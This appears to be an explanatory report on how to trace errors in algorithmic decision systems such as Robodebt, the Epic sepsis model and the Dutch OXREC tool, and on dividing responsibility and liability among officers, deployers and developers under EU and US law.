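If a payroll clerk types €1,900 instead of €900, correcting the record removes the flag. But the employer who paid the cleaner late reported the wages accurately, so there is nothing in the report to correct. The error comes from comparing wages paid in a month with wages earned in that month, and the system will repeat it for everyone whose employer pays late. Investigators can tell the two cases apart by asking whoever supplied the figure what it measures.

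Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with the incomes of hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for people who had earned more than they declared while receiving benefits. The tax office had accurate figures for people's annual earnings, but the law set benefits by what they earned each fortnight. If someone could not supply payslips or did not respond, the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as actual earnings. Government staff applied this rule themselves at first, before software took over most of the work.

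For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. She truthfully declares no income for those 13 fortnights. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rate), the calculation gives her a debt of A$450 × 13 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

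In this example the inputs are true, the arithmetic is right and no trained model is involved, so investigators who looked only for bad data or faulty code would miss the error. They have to compare the rule with the law, as government lawyers did in 2014 when they warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The Federal Court later put the total unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at more than A$1.7 billion.

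### A model that predicted the wrong thing

A trained model can also work exactly as its developer intended and still mislead the people who use it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. The developer had trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm therefore underestimated their need.

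The cost records were accurate, and the model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so testing its cost predictions would have missed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by taking patients with the same score and comparing how ill they were, which the model did not predict. At any given score, Black patients had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised their share of the patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

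The sign of this kind of fault is a score that predicts its target well but does not serve its purpose. In the benefits agency, investigators would check whether the model is good at predicting which claims staff will mark as wrong but poor at predicting which claims a thorough review would find wrong. They would need a set of thoroughly reviewed claims, including some the system never flagged.

Finding the fault in the model does not show whether it caused a particular patient's illness. If retraining the model to predict illness would have put her above the cut-off, the wrong target kept her out of the programme, but she might have become ill even with the extra help.

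### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that warns doctors of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model's accuracy is usually given as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

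Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others reported 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, a test on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the hospital's cut-off, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range for other outside tests from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

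*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already. Some tests had compared the model against labels that were not clinical diagnoses. And the model may not have suited hospitals unlike those where Epic developed it. These reasons concern different stages (the choice of inputs, testing and deployment), and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed.

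Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train it on their own records, with a clinical definition of sepsis as the target. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The older version was still running in the background there, so they could compare both on the same patients.

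| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right when the model caught 60% of sepsis cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, although at least 74% of its alerts were still false. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had copied Emory's setting, even with the same model. The study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard those early scores. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and investigators looking into the death of one of them can't use the figures in the table.

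More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results. Outside tests already existed, so a hospital among them that missed a case of sepsis could trace the error only to its own failure to look those tests up or repeat them.

### A published formula, badly installed

Many things can go wrong when a deployer implements a developer's formula, as OXREC shows. The developers trained it on 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch services applied it to their own clients, including suspects whom no court had convicted. They also redefined eleven of the thirteen facts it uses. In the Swedish data, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch services also counted volunteering and looking after one's children. In a Dutch validation study, the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

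The Dutch version also left out two factors from the original. The services removed migration background to avoid discrimination and gave everybody the same fixed allowance for it instead. The other factor was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The software calculated every score as if the person had none, so it underestimated the risk for people who did. The Inspectorate points out that the weights in such a model depend on one another, so the services should have retrained the formula after removing any factor.

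To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate took all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers and calculated each result twice, as the developers intended and as the Dutch software did it. For general reoffending, about 21% of the combinations landed in a different risk category, 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. For violent reoffending, the figure was about 6%. Each combination counts equally, whether it describes thousands of offenders or nobody, so these percentages are not shares of real people. They also include the effect of the missing facts, so the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, is not quite accurate in attributing the 21% to the software faults.

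Fixing one error can expose another. The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been in prison. Because it also swapped the formulas, these people got the right one. Fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula for the first time.

A correct score can still mislead because of how it is displayed. For men accused or convicted of sexual offences, the services also used other tools, which showed only a category. On one of them, "high" began at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while on OXREC it began at 50% for general reoffending. A probation worker who assumed the word meant the same on both tools would misjudge the man's risk. The Inspectorate treats this mistake as a risk and does not report that anyone made it. Investigators could test for it by giving workers the same case with and without the percentages and comparing their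 conclusions.

### A hundred wrongly stopped payments

Often more than one change would have prevented the harm. Suppose the benefits agency reviews 100 payments that it stopped by mistake. It finds that correct data would have prevented 40 of the mistakes, a better-trained model 25, and a check of the documents by the officer 60. These add up to 125 because some mistakes appear twice:

| What would have prevented the mistake | Payments |
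|---|---|
| Only correct data | 25 |
| Only a better-trained model | 15 |
| Only the officer's document check | 35 |
| Either correct data or the document check | 15 |
| Either a better-trained model or the document check | 10 |
| Total | 100 |

Checking documents would have prevented 60 of the mistakes. Dividing each figure by 125 would attribute 32% of the mistakes to the data, 20% to the model and 48% to the officers. Those percentages aren't useful, because they suggest that checking documents would have prevented only 48 mistakes.

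The percentages can also change without any change in what people did. Suppose someone points out that a letter to the claimant before the payment stopped would have prevented 90 of the mistakes. Adding these 90 raises the total to 215 and lowers the officers' share from 48% to 28%, although the officers opened the same number of payslips.

The number of mistakes each repair prevents also depends on which comes first. If the agency corrects the data first, it prevents 40 mistakes, and document checks then prevent 45 more. If it starts with document checks, they prevent 60 and correcting the data prevents only 25 more, so the data team could truthfully claim 40 and the document-checking team 60.

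Without the breakdown, the agency could not tell how many mistakes all three changes would prevent together. The totals of 40, 25 and 60 would also fit a set of cases in which a document check would catch every mistake that better data or a better model could prevent. The three changes together would then prevent only 60 mistakes, and the other 40 would still happen. Because the answer could be anything from 60 to 100, investigators need to record the result for each case before they add anything up.

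Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes. Suppose the system flagged a claim because of a false wage report and a false change of address, either of which would have pushed the score over the cut-off on its own. Correcting only one leaves the flag in place, so somebody testing them separately would conclude that neither mattered. When no single change prevents the harm, investigators should try changes in pairs.

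They should also test a proposed repair on cases that went well, because a retrained model might have spared 25 of these claimants but stopped payments to 30 others.

None of these counts measures blame, which depends on what each person or organisation had a duty to do.

### What gets in the way

The human part of a decision is often missing when an error is traced. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid told parliament in its letter that the probation services had corrected the swapped formulas and would pause OXREC from 12 February 2026. It regretted the errors but said that nobody could establish afterwards whether they had led probation workers to give different advice, because human judgment cannot be reconstructed.

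That is probably true for any one defendant. The workers reached the same conclusion as OXREC in 78% of cases, but the Inspectorate could not tell what they would have concluded without OXREC. The software asked for their final judgment straight after showing the result. If it had also recorded their estimate before showing the result, the Inspectorate could at least have compared the two.

The ministry gives up too early on estimating the error's effect across the group as a whole. The services could give a sample of old files to workers who have never seen them, half with the original score and half with the corrected one. Comparing the advice on the two halves would show roughly how often the error changes it. The Inspectorate also found 97 published judgments that mention an OXREC estimate, and these would be a sensible place to start looking for people the error may have affected.

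Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that auditors are used to asking people why they decided something. An auditor can't learn this from a system that keeps no record of its reasons. A chatbot will answer the question, but it will be generating a new explanation rather than retrieving an earlier one.

Version changes make errors harder to trace even when the logs survive. Epic's second sepsis model is tuned separately at each site, so two hospitals using the same product can get different scores for the same patient. A log entry that gives only the product's name is therefore of little use. The agency or hospital should keep the old version in runnable form, or require the developer to do so.

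Trade secrecy keeps outsiders from finding some errors but not others. Obermeyer and colleagues needed only scores and patient records to discover that a commercial algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. But the Inspectorate could spot the incorrect 0.512 in the Dutch software only because it had access to the code and the developers had published the correct figure, 0.571. If the formula had been secret, nobody outside the company would have known that the number was wrong. An investigator with legal powers may be able to demand a secret formula, and a deployer can write a right of access into the contract in advance.

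A claimant may ask which past cases made the model flag him, but this question usually has no good answer, even with full access. Each weight in a trained model reflects all the training records. Removing one of the 37,100 Swedish prisoners and retraining would barely change any weight in OXREC, so no single prisoner explains a Dutch defendant's score. Researchers have developed ways to estimate each record's influence without retraining, but these can be unreliable for large neural networks. Asking about groups of records is more practical. If the agency retrains its model without the claims that one overzealous office marked as wrong, and the cleaner's flag disappears, the agency has learned that the flag came from those claims.

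### Logging duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of the evidence that investigators need. Its duties cover high-risk systems:

- Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Under Article 19, the developer must keep the logs that are under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
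- Under Article 26(6), the deployer must do the same with the logs under its control.

The Omnibus postponed all three along with the other high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems that public authorities already use may have longer to comply. The Inspectorate, which finished its work before the Omnibus, gave 2 August 2030 as the date for OXREC.

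Six months is a short time to keep records, because OXREC's faults lasted seven years and a claimant may not learn that a system flagged him until he appeals. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so an agency can't store everything forever. A sensible period would run until the deadline for challenging the decision, and longer if someone challenges it.

The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. It gives a minimum list only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. That list includes the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A benefits agency has no similar list, so it could comply without recording what the officer saw on her screen.

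Some systems may fall outside the Act. The probation services argued that OXREC was not AI because it does not keep learning. The Inspectorate replied that the Act does not require this, and that OXREC counts because its weights came from data. The Inspectorate excluded the tools for sexual offences because people had devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, use the OXREC report to examine the boundary between traditional statistics and AI. If the Inspectorate is right, Robodebt's averaging rule would probably not have been AI either, and the Act would not have required anyone to log its results. An agency that wants to trace its errors should log hand-written rules the same way as trained models.

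### What the decision-maker could have noticed

An officer can fairly be expected to notice something if it was in front of her or easy to find, her training had taught her what it meant, and she had time to look. The faults in these cases differ greatly in how far they meet these conditions.

She could have noticed that a payslip disagreed with the wage report, because both were in the file. A doctor using the sepsis model would soon have noticed the false alarms, but not how many cases the model missed, since a patient without an alert looks like any other patient until he becomes ill. Nobody looking at a single patient could have seen the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found by comparing large numbers of people with the same score.

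Probation workers had no realistic chance of noticing the swapped formulas. Their screen did not show how much each fact contributed to the score, and a risk of 34% looks no more suspicious than one of 39%. A worker with a psychotic client might have noticed that the form did not ask about psychosis. But it did ask about psychological problems in general, so she could reasonably have assumed that the score took his illness into account. The services' training made doubt even harder, because in a podcast for staff they compared a worker's judgment without OXREC to tossing a coin.

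Robodebt staff were better placed to notice the error. Casual workers rarely earn the same amount every fortnight, so a row of identical figures should have looked strange to anyone who knew how the benefit worked. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the problem and told senior managers in 2017. She could see that the figures were not what people had earned without answering the legal question, which was for the department's lawyers.

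Investigators are poor judges of what was obvious, because they know how the case ended. They can reduce this bias by mixing the file with ordinary ones and giving the whole set to several officers with similar experience, the same screen and the same amount of time. If eight out of ten find the late wages, the original officer probably should have found them too. If only one does, the agency needs a better procedure more than a more careful officer.

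The same caution applies to the 60 payments that a document check would have saved. In some of those cases, the payslip may have been in another department's folder, or the officer may have had sixty files that day. If this was true of 20 of the 60, she could fairly have been expected to catch at most 40. If the agency never logged which documents she opened, it should not treat the lack of a record as proof that she opened none.

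## Dividing responsibility among the person, the deployer and the developer

An investigation can establish that a claimant would have kept his payment if someone had done any one of three things: checked the payslips, trained the model better or corrected the wage report. That finding doesn't settle who did wrong, who has to answer to the claimant or who has to pay him. People use the word "responsible" for all of these, so an agency can truthfully call its officer responsible in one sense while escaping its own responsibility in another.

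Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take four kinds of responsibility from law and philosophy:

- **Causal responsibility** is a person's actual contribution to what happened.
- **Role responsibility** consists of the duties that come with a position.
- **Moral responsibility** makes someone a fair target of praise or blame.
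- **Legal liability** is an obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty.

Suppose the benefits officer had 60 flagged claims to review in a day. She followed the flag on the cleaner's claim without opening the file and stopped a payment he was entitled to. The flag appeared because one employer had paid him late. The developer had warned the agency in writing that late wages produce false flags, and a manager had read the warning before setting the workload.

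| Kind of responsibility | Who has it here | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The officer, the manager, the developer and the late-paying employer | The payment would probably have continued if any one of them had acted differently |
| Role | The officer for the review, the manager for the time to do it, the developer for accurate documentation | Each had a different job |
| Moral blame | Mostly the manager | He knew that flags were often wrong and that nobody had time to check them |
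| Legal liability | Usually the agency | It owes the claimant the missing money, whoever was at fault |

The employer did as much as anyone to cause the flag, but its only duty to the agency was to report accurately what it had paid. If the officer had been given half an hour for the file and spent it on something else, most of the blame would shift to her, but the agency would still owe the money.

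### How much of the pattern comes from the person

Douer and Meyer, who are engineers, tried to put a number on causal responsibility. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. Their score is the uncertainty left in a person's action once we know the recommendation, divided by the total uncertainty in the action:

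H(action | recommendation) / H(action)

Suppose a system recommends stopping half of all payments and continuing the other half, and an officer departs from 5% of the recommendations of each kind. She stops half of the payments overall, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Somebody who knows the recommendation can predict her action with 95% confidence, which leaves

−(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits.

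Her score is therefore about 0.29. An officer who always follows the recommendation scores zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation also knows what she will do.

To calculate the score, an agency needs only the frequencies of recommendations and actions. It doesn't need to know whether anybody opened a file, and this produces some strange results:

| What the officer does with these recommendations | Score |
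|---|---|
| Signs every one unread | 0 |
| Reads every file and finds that the recommendation is right each time | 0 |
| Departs from 5% of each kind after finding errors | 0.29 |
| Departs from a random 5% of each kind without reading anything | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0 |

A reviewer who makes no mistakes still scores less than 1 if the system's flags are at all informative. In the earlier example, an officer who decided all 10,000 claims correctly would score about 0.63 (0.090 bits out of 0.141), because the flags carry some information about which claims are wrong, and therefore about her decisions.

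The score is more useful for checking how an office works than for judging an individual. If officers using that system scored close to zero, the agency should worry, because three in four flags are wrong and someone should be departing from them. Douer and Meyer make a similar point with a model of a perfectly rational operator who has the final say over what a weapon system attacks. When the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's score fell below 20%, so requiring a human to decide gave the human little influence.

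The model also describes real behaviour fairly well. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the predicted responsibility scores correlated strongly with people's measured scores and with their own sense of responsibility. The exception was people who were poor at the task and relied too little on a much better system, taking on more responsibility than would have been best for the results.

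Douer and Meyer hope that the measure might protect operators from liability for outcomes they barely influenced. Their concern is reasonable, but a court that used the measure to assess fault would give officers a reason to stop reading files, because the less they added to the system's output, the less liable they would be.

### Whether one outcome depended on one act

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures how far an outcome depended on a particular act. If *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing the act would change the outcome, the act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if the act was not a cause. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the winner's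 six voters has a degree of 1.

Suppose an agency stops a payment if at least two of three reviewers vote to stop it, and all three do. No reviewer alone could have saved the payment. But if one had voted to continue it, each of the other two votes would have been decisive. So *k* = 1, and each reviewer has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the vote had been two to one, the two who voted to stop would each have a degree of 1 and the dissenter 0. The three degrees of 1/2 in the unanimous vote add up to 1.5, so, as with other overlapping causes, the agency can't use them as shares to divide up the compensation.

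The officer who signs every flag unread scores 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure, but her degree of responsibility for stopping the cleaner's payment is 1, since the payment would have continued if she had pressed the other button. The two scores are compatible because the first measures what she added to the overall pattern of decisions, while the second measures how much this decision depended on her.

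*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) states the common view that an agent without causal influence cannot bear blame, moral responsibility or legal liability. This view is plausible for an officer whose software stops a payment no matter which button she presses. It does not excuse an officer who signs everything, because she could have influenced the result.

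Her duty to give reasons comes from her role and doesn't depend on her influence. The claimant lost his income through a decision the law gave to her, and he is entitled to the reasons for it even if every other officer would have decided the same way. An officer with no real power over the result should say so instead of signing as if she had decided, and the agency must then find somebody who can answer the claimant.

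Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before they acted. They imagine a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who gave a drug without knowing that it harms people with high blood pressure may be fully responsible for a death in the causal sense and have no blame. A lawyer could answer that the side effect was well documented, and that we should calculate the blame from what the doctor ought to have known.

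The officer's blame also depends on which beliefs we use to calculate it. Suppose she heard that the system classifies 94.7% of claims correctly and took this to mean that a flag is wrong about 5% of the time. Her degree of blame for wrongly stopping a payment on a flag alone is about 0.05. If she had known the true figure, it would be about 0.75. She can hardly be expected to work out that figure while handling claims, so much of the fault for her ignorance lies with the agency, which could have measured it. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions do not settle moral responsibility, because they leave out a person's intentions and alternatives.

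### Harm for which nobody seems to be to blame

Some philosophers think learning systems can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap*. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The developer of a machine with fixed rules can in principle predict its behaviour, and an operator who ignores the instructions is at fault. But nobody wrote the rules a learning machine follows, and those rules may keep changing after delivery. Matthias concluded that neither the developer nor the operator of such a machine has enough control to deserve the blame.

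In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thought it unfair to blame programmers who had disclosed that the weapon might behave unpredictably, or a commander who could not control its choice of targets. He also thought that nobody can really punish a machine. He argued that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody must be answerable for deaths in war.

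Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about machines that act by themselves, whereas a recommendation goes to a person who decides. That person fills the responsibility gap only if she can judge the recommendation, and an officer with 60 files may have little more control than Sparrow's commander.

A better reply is that people can foresee harm without predicting each output. An agency that knows three in four flags are wrong can't say which claimants will unfairly lose their rent money, but it can say that many will if officers stop payments on flags alone. The agency is to blame if it lets them do so. This leaves a gap in responsibility only for errors that careful testing would not have revealed. Such accidents also happen without machine learning, as when a new drug turns out to have a very rare side effect.

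Daniel Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He argues that people can hold someone responsible in several ways, such as demanding an explanation or imposing a sanction, and can adapt these practices to new technology. The cleaner can demand an answer from the agency even if nobody there deserves punishment. That seems right, but someone entitled to demand an answer doesn't always get one. When a bank refuses a loan because of another company's score, the bank and the company can each tell the applicant to ask the other.

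Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the debate has treated several problems as one:

- In a **culpability gap**, harm occurs but nobody meets the conditions for blame.
- In a **moral accountability gap**, the people involved can't make sense of their own part in the decision, like an officer who does not know why she stopped a payment.
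- In a **public accountability gap**, citizens can't get an account of a decision from the officials who made it.
- In an **active responsibility gap**, people don't know their duties to prevent harm or can't carry them out. A developer who never learns that an agency stops payments on flags alone is in this position.

Separating the gaps is helpful because each needs its own remedy. Compensation would pay the cleaner's rent but would not tell him why he lost his income, and a clear explanation of the flag would not give officers more time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to design both the technology and the work around it so that decisions respond to the relevant human reasons and somebody understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Many existing systems do not meet that standard, but somebody still has to answer for them.

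In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) accept that opaque medical systems create real gaps in responsibility. They propose that the parties involved volunteer for some of the responsibility, even for harm that is not strictly their fault. The weakness of the proposal is that it relies on volunteers. A developer that expects a lawsuit has good reason not to volunteer, while a doctor who has to face the patient may take on more than her share.

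Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, describe a disagreement about whether the parties should divide responsibility or share it. They favour joint accountability, partly because it discourages scapegoating. Dividing responsibility is clearer, since each party answers for its own task, but it misses errors that no party's task covers. For example, the developer may have built what the agency ordered and the employers may have reported their payments accurately, while nobody checked whether wages paid in May belonged to April. If the parties share responsibility, they all answer for that error, but each may wait for the others to prevent it.

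An agency can probably get most of both benefits by giving each task to a named person and making one office answer to claimants for the whole decision. That office would have to get information from the developer so that the claimant doesn't have to.

### The person nearest the failure

If nobody settles these questions in advance, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

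One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They stalled the plane. Accounts of the crash put much of the blame on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

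The benefits officer would be a crumple zone if her agency gave her 60 files a day, required her to sign every one and disciplined her for the mistakes. In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) calls this "agency without authority". She adds that the same institution can instead claim, when it suits, that the system acted alone. Air Canada tried this in 2024, arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements after it wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument. An American court similarly refused, in a later case, to let officials blame ChatGPT for the humanities grants they cancelled.

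*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a different failure, "unowned judgment", in which a judgment shaped by AI enters important work and no accountable person can answer for its consequences. The paper contrasts a reviewer who reaches her own view and uses AI only to improve the wording with someone who formally signs a judgment that came largely from the system. An agency can create both a crumple zone and an unowned judgment in the same case if it disciplines the officer but the claimant never learns why his payment stopped.

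Not everyone involved in a failure should be excused. If ProPublica's account is right, the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches had the medical training and authority to refuse, and the decision required a doctor. A junior officer who would lose her job for working slowly has a much better excuse. A fair judgment of either depends on whether they could have prevented the mistake with the time, information and authority they had, and on what they would have risked by trying.

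### Whom people blame after AI advice

Decision-makers may hope that a system's advice will protect them from blame. In experiments it does so only a little.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between taking 100 points for themselves and taking 60 while a charity received 40. Some first read advice written by GPT-4 or by another person. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points, which were worth real money, to reduce a decision-maker's earnings.

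| The decision-maker chose selfishly after | Points spent on punishment, on average |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Advice to be selfish | 4.34 |
| Advice to be generous | 6.12 |

Following bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring good advice increased it. People punished those who followed selfish AI advice about as much as those who followed selfish human advice (4.33 against 4.35). When Leib and colleagues asked who was responsible, people put slightly more responsibility on the decision-maker if the adviser was an AI, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory. The selfish choosers also knew they were being selfish, unlike an officer who stops a payment because she believes a wrong flag.

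Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied mistakes whose source was unclear. Across four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member lending team at a bank that had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants. They assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, to a human team member when the other member was an AI rather than a person, even when they imagined themselves as that team member. The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person. The studies used short imagined scenarios, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance.

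These results are compatible. Following advice seems to reduce a person's blame somewhat, but perhaps by less when people think the adviser cannot be blamed.

Restricting people's options can also change how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone and had seconds to choose an action when it got into trouble. An AI blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving them with six, four, two or one. On the last flight, the drone crashed whatever they chose. People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Whether the others had two, four or six made no clear difference.

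The participants rated the developer's responsibility about the same in every group, so they did not shift the responsibility they no longer felt onto the developer. Their ratings of the AI are harder to interpret, because the paper's abstract reports no change while its results include a significant difference between people who had one available action and people who had six. An agency whose software offers its officers only a "confirm" button should expect them to feel less responsible, and it can't assume that anyone else will feel more responsible instead.

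### Product liability in the European Union

Whoever is to blame, an injured patient also needs to know who will pay. The patient usually has to prove negligence to make a doctor pay. Under product liability, the patient has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. The new Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer is liable as the manufacturer. A hospital that only uses the system is not liable as a manufacturer, but it may become so if it substantially modifies the system outside the developer's control. A hospital that plans to retrain a diagnostic tool itself should therefore take legal advice first.

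Injured people often can't prove that complex software was defective, because the developer has all the evidence. The Directive deals with this in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** If claimants present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
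- **Presumed cause.** If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Excessive difficulty.** Proof may remain excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex. The court then presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

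The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. A missed diagnosis does not prove a defect, because a defect under the Directive depends on the safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a screening tool to catch every case.

If a defect in the system and someone else's error, such as the doctor's, together caused the injury, the developer remains liable to the patient for the full damage, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. The developer can still argue that the doctor would have made the same decision without the system. A diagnosis that the doctor recorded before seeing the output would be very good evidence on that point.

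The Directive doesn't help the cleaner. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim either, so a rejected job applicant can't use the Directive, however badly the software worked.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, which national law can extend to financial loss and discrimination. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

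The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters less for decisions made on advice than one might think, because the proposal's recitals excluded harm that followed from a human assessment and a human act when the AI had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that causation is then no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That is true if the person really assessed the case. If an officer signs every flag, the claimant faces much the same difficulty as one whose payment the software stopped automatically, since both have to find out what went wrong inside the system.

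### *Mobley v. Workday*

A U.S. hiring case is testing whether a developer can be liable for discrimination when its customers make the final decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Montgomery reports that Workday says its software only evaluates qualifications and that employers make the decisions.

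In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed part of Mobley's case against Workday to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. When employers delegate a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, the company that does it can be liable under federal discrimination law. Lin relied on Mobley's allegation that the software took part in the decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. In May 2025, she also let applicants aged 40 and over pursue an age discrimination claim together.

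On 22 June 2026 she ruled that Workday must answer claims that its screening tools violated the Americans with Disabilities Act and California's civil-rights law. Mobley's side alleges, among other things, that the tools used gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. A person who spent a year in treatment may have such a gap, so software that penalizes gaps can disadvantage disabled applicants without any record of who is disabled. These rulings only allow the claims to go forward, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

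If the agency theory survives, Workday's liability will depend partly on how employers used its scores. A recruiter who reads every application and treats the score as one opinion still makes the decision, but one who never sees the low-scoring applicants has in effect let the software reject them, whatever the contract says about who chooses.

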